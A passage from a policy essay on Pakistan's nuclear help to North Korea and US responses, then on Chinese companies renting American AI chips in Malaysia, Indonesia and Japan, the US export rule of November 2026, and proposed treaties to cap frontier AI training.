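The confrontation led to the collapse of the Agreed Framework. North Korea expelled the inspectors who had been guarding its spent fuel, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and reprocessed the fuel. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the fuel held enough plutonium for about five or six weapons. In October 2006, North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, using plutonium. The Americans had acted on an enrichment programme that was years away from producing a bomb, and they lost a freeze on plutonium, which North Korea could use sooner.

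US officials treated Pakistan far more gently. Musharraf called the charge "absolutely baseless", and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice said they believed him. But they would not say that there had never been any cooperation. In remarks quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Update* (2003), Powell was careful to use the present tense, reporting Musharraf's "four hundred percent assurance" that no such exchange was "taking place now". He also warned that any further contact with North Korea would have consequences.

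A reporter asked the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer whether countries that had helped North Korea might lose American aid. He answered that many things people had done before the attacks of September 2001 had changed, because "September 11th changed the world". In November the *Washington Post* reported that Pakistan had continued its nuclear help until three months earlier, well after it had become an American ally against al-Qaeda. If that report was right, Fleischer's answer did not excuse Pakistan, because the help had continued after the attacks. *Dawn* reported that officials declined to discuss the story directly and stressed Pakistan's value.

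### Penalties for missiles only

On 12 March 2003 the State Department told Congress that it had reviewed the possible nuclear transfers and that the facts did "not warrant the imposition of sanctions". On 24 March it penalised KRL and Changgwang Sinyong again. VOA reported that the penalties were for an alleged barter of missiles for nuclear technology, and that officials were reluctant to give details, partly because of sensitive relations with Pakistan.

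The U.S. State Department then said in a correction, *U.S. Imposes Penalties on N. Korean, Pakistani Entities* (2003), that the penalties were for one missile-related transfer and did not concern "any other activity, including nuclear-related ones".

Musharraf's memoir gives a different explanation. He writes that suspicion had grown so strong that American law required sanctions, which would have been "disastrous" for Pakistan, but that he had by then built a relationship of trust with President Bush, who "imposed sanctions only on KRL". Musharraf was not an expert on American law and may have been boasting about his friendship with Bush, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the case against his own country.

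Other evidence suggests that the alliance protected Pakistan. After the September 2001 attacks, Armitage drew up a list of demands for Pakistan's intelligence chief. According to the investigation that Dawn summarised, the administration briefly debated including Khan but decided that it could not push Musharraf any harder. Feroz Hassan Khan, then a director in the Pakistani army's nuclear planning staff, thought there "would have been a positive response" to such a demand. The United States also waived all its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan after the attacks. In December 2002 it chose not to sanction Yemen for buying North Korean Scuds, citing Yemen's support against terrorism as one reason, but it sanctioned North Korea for selling them.

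The alliance is only part of the explanation, because the United States also imposed no nuclear penalties for the trade with North Korea between 1998 and September 2001, when Pakistan mattered less to it. Incomplete evidence and the agencies' wish to keep watching Khan better explain those years. The need for Pakistan's help best explains the American response from October 2002, when officials were confident enough about North Korea's enrichment programme to confront its government but asked little of Pakistan, which they believed had supplied the programme. Pakistan had benefited from the same need during the Afghan war of the 1980s.

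By the time of the March 2003 decision, American officials had suspected the nuclear trade for about three years and the public had known of it for five months.

### Khan's confession and Musharraf's admissions

Evidence about Khan's other customers finally forced Pakistan to act. In mid-2003, IAEA inspectors found traces of enriched uranium in Iran that suggested imported equipment. That September in New York, CIA director George Tenet showed Musharraf detailed drawings of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, with part numbers, dates and signatures. Musharraf writes that he was lost for words. Later that year, authorities seized centrifuge parts on the ship *BBC China*, which was bound for Libya. In December, Libya renounced its weapons programmes and named Pakistan as its source.

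The Libyan disclosures also revealed that Libya had received uranium hexafluoride. Heinonen reports that North Korea delivered it through Pakistan at about the time it was getting its centrifuges. North Korea therefore seems to have supplied Khan's network as well as bought from it.

Pakistan opened an investigation in November 2003. In early February 2004 Khan confessed on television that he had spread nuclear technology, and said he alone was responsible. Musharraf pardoned him almost at once and put him under house arrest. Musharraf writes that he wanted to avoid a public trial of a national hero. A trial would also have allowed Khan to name others.

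Accounts still differed over who had known what. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the United States had been giving Pakistan information about illegal nuclear activities for years. Musharraf maintains in his memoir that, before Tenet's visit, both he and the Americans had suspicions but no concrete evidence.

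Khan's confession covered North Korea as well as Iran and Libya, and Bush named all three in a speech on 11 February. Six days later, Musharraf told an interviewer that Pakistan's investigation had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. He admitted the North Korean sale in an August 2005 interview with Kyodo, before the 2006 memoir that the Congressional Research Service cites as his first admission.

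His admission had no visible effect on American policy. Two days after the interview, a State Department spokesman said that Musharraf had denied any knowledge by his government or military, and "we take him at his word" (Dawn). Bush was less trusting in private. He complained to Vladimir Putin about what Musharraf had passed on from Khan's interrogation: "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming" (Firstpost, quoting transcripts the National Security Archive obtained through a lawsuit). By November 2006 the administration had still not sought sanctions against Pakistan over the nuclear transfers.

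### The plant shown to Siegfried Hecker

For several more years, outsiders could not be sure how far North Korea had got with the technology. An American intelligence report to Congress covering 2004 did not mention enrichment. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme until 2009, when it announced first that it would enrich uranium and then that its experiments had succeeded.

In early November 2010, officials at Yongbyon told Jack Pritchard, a visiting former American envoy, about a new plant. This surprised the foreign ministry, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Pritchard suggested that the ministry let inspectors see the plant, or at least Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon before.

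Hecker visited the Yongbyon plant on 12 November 2010. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), he describes looking down through windows into two long halls. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw neat rows of them, 2,000 in all according to his guides. They said the plant was already enriching uranium for reactor fuel, which he could not verify. He calculated that the centrifuges, if rearranged, could produce up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, close to what the Congressional Research Service considers enough for one or two weapons.

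Hecker had been inside the building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. North Korea had since rebuilt the interior and installed centrifuges there, in the middle of its best-known nuclear site. Hecker writes that the plant had gone undetected, and he worried that there was another elsewhere.

His guides said that construction had begun only in April 2009. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that an experienced developer needs four to five years to get from testing single centrifuges to running a plant of this size. North Korea must therefore have done much of the work earlier, at a place that Heinonen says remains unknown. Outsiders had finally seen an enrichment plant, but it could not have been the one that the CIA's paper had described eight years earlier, in 2002.

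The guides also insisted that the equipment was home-made. They denied that the centrifuges were P-1s, and their description of the materials led Hecker to think the machines were probably P-2s. He told the *Washington Post* that a Pakistani design, Pakistani training and access to Pakistan's procurement network had allowed North Korea to "put the pieces together".

### Did Khan act alone?

Khan withdrew his confession in 2008. According to the Taipei Times, he told reporters by telephone that a North Korean plane had carried centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading. Arab News' *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery* quotes him as saying that the army had "complete knowledge" of the shipment and that it "must have gone" with Musharraf's consent. The phrase "must have gone" suggests that he was inferring Musharraf's approval and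 had not witnessed it.

According to the disputed 1998 letter from Jon Byong Ho, which the *Washington Post* published in July 2011, North Korea had paid $3 million to one Pakistani officer, and half a million dollars and some jewellery to another. North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* reproduces much of the newspaper's story.

In an accompanying account, Khan said that North Korea was complaining in 1996 about late payments for its missiles, and that Jehangir Karamat, a senior general who soon became army chief, asked for money for secret army funds in return for releasing the payments. Khan said he delivered $500,000 in cash. According to Khan, when Karamat wanted more, Kang offered another $2.5 million in exchange for help with enrichment. Khan said he carried that money to Karamat too, in a canvas bag and three cartons, one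 with fruit on top.

Karamat called the allegations malicious and untrue, and the other officer, Zulfiqar Khan, called the letter a fabrication. A Pakistani official pointed out that it had no letterhead or seal. Heinonen replied that the North Korean letters he had seen usually had no letterhead, and that he had heard similar stories from senior Pakistanis about payments. American officials thought the signature looked authentic and the contents fitted what they knew. DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* notes that Henderson could not authenticate the letter himself.

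Pakistani investigators reportedly found no trace of the money in Karamat's accounts. That would clear him of keeping it, but it would not disprove Khan's claim that the money went to secret army funds. Musharraf's government questioned Karamat in 2004 and appointed him ambassador to the United States ten months later.

Khan plausibly had unusual freedom. Musharraf writes that for decades nobody audited Khan's spending and that Khan managed his own security. Khan sold to Iran and Libya through a private network, and a Dubai bank account holding millions of dollars suggests that he profited, though he said it belonged to associates and a charity. But his independence explains the North Korean trade less well. That trade used visitors and aircraft that were in Pakistan under a government contract and, if Abbas is right, it needed the army's permission.

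Musharraf's memoir also undermines his claim that the army knew nothing. He writes that Khan reported to a major general, who reported to the army chief, and that as army chief he had heard of the secret briefings in 1999. He also writes that he put the weapons programme under formal army oversight in February 2000, so any centrifuges that left later that year did so after he had tightened control. He nevertheless assured the Americans in 2002 that the accusations were baseless.

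Some senior officers therefore probably knew about the nuclear dealings and did too little to stop them. It is much less certain that they approved the sale, because the direct evidence comes from Khan or through him. Heinonen goes further and thinks the help probably came under the government's missile agreement, and the IAEA also had information suggesting this. Musharraf acknowledged both the agreement and the centrifuges but denied that they were connected.

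Pakistan prevented outsiders from settling the question. In 2005 it agreed in principle to send centrifuges to the IAEA for tests but refused to let inspectors interview Khan, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*. An American inquiry into the alleged payments ended inconclusively at about the same time, because Karamat denied the payments and investigators could not question Khan. In a 2010 interview with The Washington Times, Musharraf still defended keeping the Americans away from Khan. He said Pakistan had interrogated Khan and shared the results, and that it was "insulting" to imply it was incapable of doing so.

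## Training AI on chips in third countries, 2022–2026

To flight-test a missile abroad, a state had to send engineers to its partner's coast, where their work was eventually noticed. A Chinese company can often train an AI model on American chips abroad by renting them and using them over a network. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, most of the engineers stay in China, and the company transfers the finished model to China as a file. In this section, the company is the sponsor and the country with the data centre is the host. American law mostly allowed this arrangement until November 2026.

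### Why the chip controls did not cover renting

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences for shipments of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded with weaker models for Chinese customers. A year later the bureau extended the requirement to those models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) describes the new rule, which kept the licence requirement for all of China and took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule also introduced total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that the bureau still uses.

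Since that month the bureau has also required a licence to supply such chips, wherever they are going, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed this requirement in May 2026.

A Chinese company therefore could not simply buy the chips for its subsidiary in Singapore, but it could rent them from another company there. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. Export law is about moving goods, software and technology, but a cloud customer only sends in data and gets results back, while the chips stay where they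 are and keep the same owner.

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the trained model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training was still allowed. The UN arms embargo on South Africa had left a similar gap for foreigners using the country's missile range.

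### What Chinese companies rented

Nobody has published a register of contracts for training AI abroad, so most of the evidence comes from newspapers. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. More of this work had moved abroad after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. A year later the *New York Times* reported on one such site, a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba there.

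The work was not always done remotely. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers on a smaller project flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur for a short visit, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training a model on about 300 servers that their employer had rented in Malaysia. The engineers planned to bring back the model's parameters, a few hundred gigabytes that would fit on a single drive.

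The best-documented contract involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* traced the chips through four companies. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, for about $100 million, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which installed them in Jakarta. INF Tech was to be Indosat's customer. The racks held 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips, 72 in each. Blackwell chips were too powerful for Nvidia to sell to China. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American export controls.

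Each step was apparently legal, even though Inspur, a Chinese server company under American trade restrictions, owned about a third of Aivres. The chain looks a little like Consen's, with several companies between the maker and the user. But Consen's companies hid a missile from export officials, while INF Tech's suppliers could legally sell to their customer and had no need to hide it.

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, another of the largest Chinese technology companies, had secured much of a stock of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. It did so through Datasection, a former marketing-data company that had moved into AI data centres, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Japan is a close American ally with strict export controls of its own, so a Chinese company could find chips even in a country that was neither lax nor hostile to the United States.

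These reports establish that Chinese companies had access to the chips, but they provide much less information about which models the companies trained on them or how large those models were.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggled chips, by contrast, physically go to China, usually with false paperwork. Once they are there, no American official or foreign data center operator can switch them off. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because so little was known about the scale of the smuggling.

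The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a criminal case on 1 October 2026 against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, who faces three counts over servers allegedly sent to China. Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false documents in four federal cases since 2025.

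The same company can openly rent computing power to Chinese customers and be suspected of smuggling chips into China. The main example is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), it grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. American officials suspect that some of those chips went on to China.

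*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives the chronology that the Commerce and Justice departments released on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

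*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning to Singapore, and that investigations continue. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

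In their statement, American officials promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crime that "may have occurred", but they announced no charges. After two years of investigation, they officially suspect diversion but have not proved it. If all the chips are still in Malaysia, Megaspeed's business with Chinese customers was probably lawful for most of that time.

The case might have drawn little attention without a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. As with Pakistan's centrifuges, officials had known enough to worry for some time,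 and wider diplomacy seems to have affected their response.

### The abandoned rule and the unfinished bill

The United States had twice tried to deal with third countries more generally. The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. It would have sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, could have bought chips fairly freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off. Most of the rest, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, would have faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to exceed it. The rule would also have controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of the most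 advanced closed models, defined partly as those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

A national ceiling would have limited the computing power a host country could offer any customer, Chinese or not. This made it a strong barrier to offshore training, and it was also the main reason governments and chip companies disliked the ceiling. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months.

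Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. It would extend the export-control statute to remote access, so that the bureau could require a licence for the service as well as the chip. Lawler told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" existing controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the administration acted on its own.

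Meanwhile the administration had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that same January, let officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The conditions already covered remote access. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to describe how the buyer would keep out forbidden remote users and list any intended cloud customers in China and several other countries.

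### The rule of November 2026

The bureau released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing before. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

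The rule requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. It applies worldwide, so it covers Tencent's arrangement in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau sets the limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. If an operator imports chips for an innocent purpose and later rents them to a Chinese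 developer, the change of use itself requires a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original sale.

A data centre that already provided computing above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, "or face future export restrictions" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Because the threat is to future supply, it matters a great deal to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less to one that is content to keep the machines it has.

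Under a second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Together the two parts address renting and smuggling, though the second applies to many companies that do neither.

There are two large exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the suppliers file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This favours American cloud companies over local ones. The other covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. It helps companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems, but it may be hard to police because much the same chips can also train language models.

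The bureau also threatens host governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It may put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them. Congress threatened Israel's military aid in a similar way in 1986, but a threat to trade also works on countries that receive no aid.

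The rule also closes a related route by tightening checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the countries now subject to licensing. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule requires a licence and is not a ban. The bureau promises to review applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences officials grant. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may find their past contracts in doubt.

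### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. If it can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia often advertises twice that speed by using a shortcut that the bureau doesn't count.) The H200 has the same processing speed and therefore the same TPP, which is below the ceiling of 21,000 that the bureau set in January 2026 for chips it might license to China.

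12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is about 758. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the version in INF Tech's racks performs about 5,000 trillion.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number of chips above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 301 |

INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Five of its 32 racks would be enough to exceed the threshold. Even at the B200's lower figure, the cluster's total would be almost seven times the threshold.

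How strict this limit is depends on what the customer wants to do. The Diffusion Rule's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a useful benchmark for a very large training run. Suppose a developer trains with 16-bit numbers and gets 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, which is typical of a well-run cluster. A cluster at the threshold would then perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second and take more than ten years to finish such a run. INF Tech's cluster would take about sixteen months, and a cluster of 10,000 B200s, smaller than Datasection's total stock, would take a little over four months.

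Training with 8-bit numbers might halve these times, and better algorithms can reduce the number of operations a good model needs. Even so, no one renting just under the threshold could train a model on that scale in a useful time. They would have enough computing power to train smaller models, adapt existing ones, and serve a fair number of users.

The limit looks weakest when a company is serving users rather than training a model. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, which would normally make the data centres "linked". Running a finished model does not, so a Chinese company could put separate copies in ten unconnected data centres, each with 750 H100s, and every site would be under the threshold. The bureau says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so this seems to be a gap, unless officials interpret "linked" very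 broadly.

### The arguments over cloud controls

The case for the rule is that it makes little sense to refuse to sell a chip to a Chinese developer because of what the developer might do with it, then let the same developer use the chip in Johor. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, made this argument when the rule came out. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The reports on Alibaba, INF Tech and Tencent support him on the facts. Companies were getting chips abroad that they could not buy at home, in much larger quantities than an occasional experiment would need.

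Supporters can also argue that the rule gives American officials leverage. A Chinese company that depends on rented chips can lose them when its licence expires, and officials can now set the terms for renewing it. But this leverage lasts only as long as the companies keep renting, and if officials refuse every application, they will have nothing left to withdraw. If Trump is right about why Lutnick delayed over Megaspeed, the trade truce with China also gave Beijing some leverage over American enforcement.

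Opponents of strict cloud controls worry about losing sight of what Chinese developers are doing. A data centre's operator knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. If those developers move to data centres inside China, American officials lose that source of information. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that governments require cloud providers to verify large customers and report the most advanced training, which they saw as a more precise tool than restricting chips.

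Loss of visibility is a good objection to a ban, but a weaker one to the rule as written. Before November 2026 that visibility was mostly theoretical, because no general American rule required a Malaysian operator to report what Alibaba was training. Operators must now investigate their customers' ownership, and a company that wants a licence must explain itself. The United States could therefore learn more than before, if enough Chinese companies think a licence is worth applying for.

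Enforcement is the more serious problem. The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and a customer can hide its parent company behind the same kind of shell companies that smugglers use. Checking who owns a customer takes staff, and Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that the bureau had a single export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Dennis, writing after the new rule, says the bureau's budget is still a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling cases it polices. Its workload now also includes every large data centre with Chinese customers and licence applications from five countries. The case of Megaspeed, a single company well known to Nvidia, has already taken two years.

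The rule will probably work best against contracts like Tencent's, where a listed company in an allied country depends on Nvidia for its next order of chips and has a reputation to protect. It will be much harder to apply to a small operator with a dishonest customer.

Restrictions also affect China's own chip industry. Nvidia has long argued that they hand its market to Huawei and other Chinese makers. A company that can neither buy nor rent the best American chips has more reason to adapt its software to Chinese ones, and may not switch back. But the shift to Chinese chips was happening anyway. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made specially for them. Chinese makers could not produce enough advanced chips to meet demand at the time, which is partly why companies went to Malaysia and Japan. The more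 likely result is a shortage for some years and a stronger domestic industry later. How much weight to give each depends largely on whether one thinks the next few years of AI matter more than the following ten.

### How hosts and China responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investors committed 123.5 billion ringgit to data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that projects dependent on Chinese demand are now at risk. By 13 November, before the rule came out, the Megaspeed scandal had made new controls seem likely, and bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of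 all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. It had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, but these did not cover foreigners' use of the chips within Malaysia. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and how they use advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). His ministry said the next day that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

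After the rule appeared, Johari said operators should comply with it. He also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had an answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By 24 November the United States had blacklisted entities in Malaysia, and the government was preparing to warn operators about dealing with them.

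Argentina's air force and South Africa's Armscor wanted the foreign work for their own purposes, but Malaysia wants the investment and has no obvious stake in the quality of Alibaba's next model. Its cooperation may still have limits if cooperating means losing half of its planned data centres.

Singapore's response was more reserved. It was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), and it had agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed with the United States.

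China objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an example of long-arm jurisdiction (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Neither ministry specified the countermeasures. The rule had come out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

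The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or how it counts linked data centres. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

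## How far the weapons cases apply to a limit on frontier AI

American chip rules, including the one from November 2026, restrict who may use the best chips but do not limit how capable a model anyone may train. Some researchers want governments to add such a limit because they fear that nobody could control a much more capable system. A developer who wanted to exceed the limit could look for a country willing to host the work, as Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm did when political pressure in West Germany made its missile business difficult.

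A limit on frontier AI in one country would probably not hold for long, even if nobody moved abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country had to, they expected the next developer to catch up within a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. They propose a draft treaty that also deals with countries that refuse to sign.

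### What a treaty would ask of host countries

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of any system above an agreed amount of computing power. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is much more specific about hosts.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members must also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

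The draft forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips, so a member could not escape these duties by doing only part of the work. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have to stop their part of it. The UN embargo on South Africa had no such clause, so it was unclear whether Israel could lawfully use the missile range at Overberg.

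The training cap is worded slightly more loosely. A member may not let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed it. A company registered in a member country presumably remains within that country's jurisdiction when it rents chips elsewhere, but negotiators would be wise to state this explicitly.

Countries outside the treaty would face much harsher treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members could also watch them with satellites and spies, and share what they found. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban these rentals too. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" against it. These include sabotage over computer networks, seizure of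 chips and military strikes on data centres, though sanctions and diplomacy should normally come first.

None of the rules in the weapons cases was nearly as strict as the AI treaty's would be. The Missile Technology Control Regime had no penalties of its own, and North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters before leaving.

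Such threats would probably deter a country like Malaysia, which wants investment and has no stake in any particular model. They are less convincing against a host with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like their draft.

Another proposal would use foreign territory to support a treaty. Members could place their most important AI facilities in third countries, with the chips serving as a kind of deposit. The host country could confiscate or destroy the facilities if their owner withdrew from the treaty.

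A more modest proposal came in November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power among customers, safety work and research into stronger models, and for an independent auditor to check the disclosures. Companies would then cap the share used for research into stronger models, for example at 15 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They consider that too little, except as time to agree on something more durable.

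For work abroad, the weak point is that the company's records may be incomplete. An auditor can compare the logged work with the chips the company admits to using, but a cluster rented through a front company would be missing from both. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could still misreport the equivalent of 60,000.

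### How long the weapons partnerships stayed hidden

The table shows how long each weapons partnership lasted before outsiders discovered it. Nuclear and missile work are listed separately because their dates differ widely. Years in brackets count from the start of the partnership.

| Arrangement | Start | Foreign intelligence knew | Partnership became public | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and South Africa, uranium for tritium | 1976 | No published evidence | February 1994 (18) | Apparently the late 1970s (1–3) |
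| Israel and South Africa, missiles | April 1975 | By January 1989 (14) | October 1989 (14½) | January 1992 (17) |
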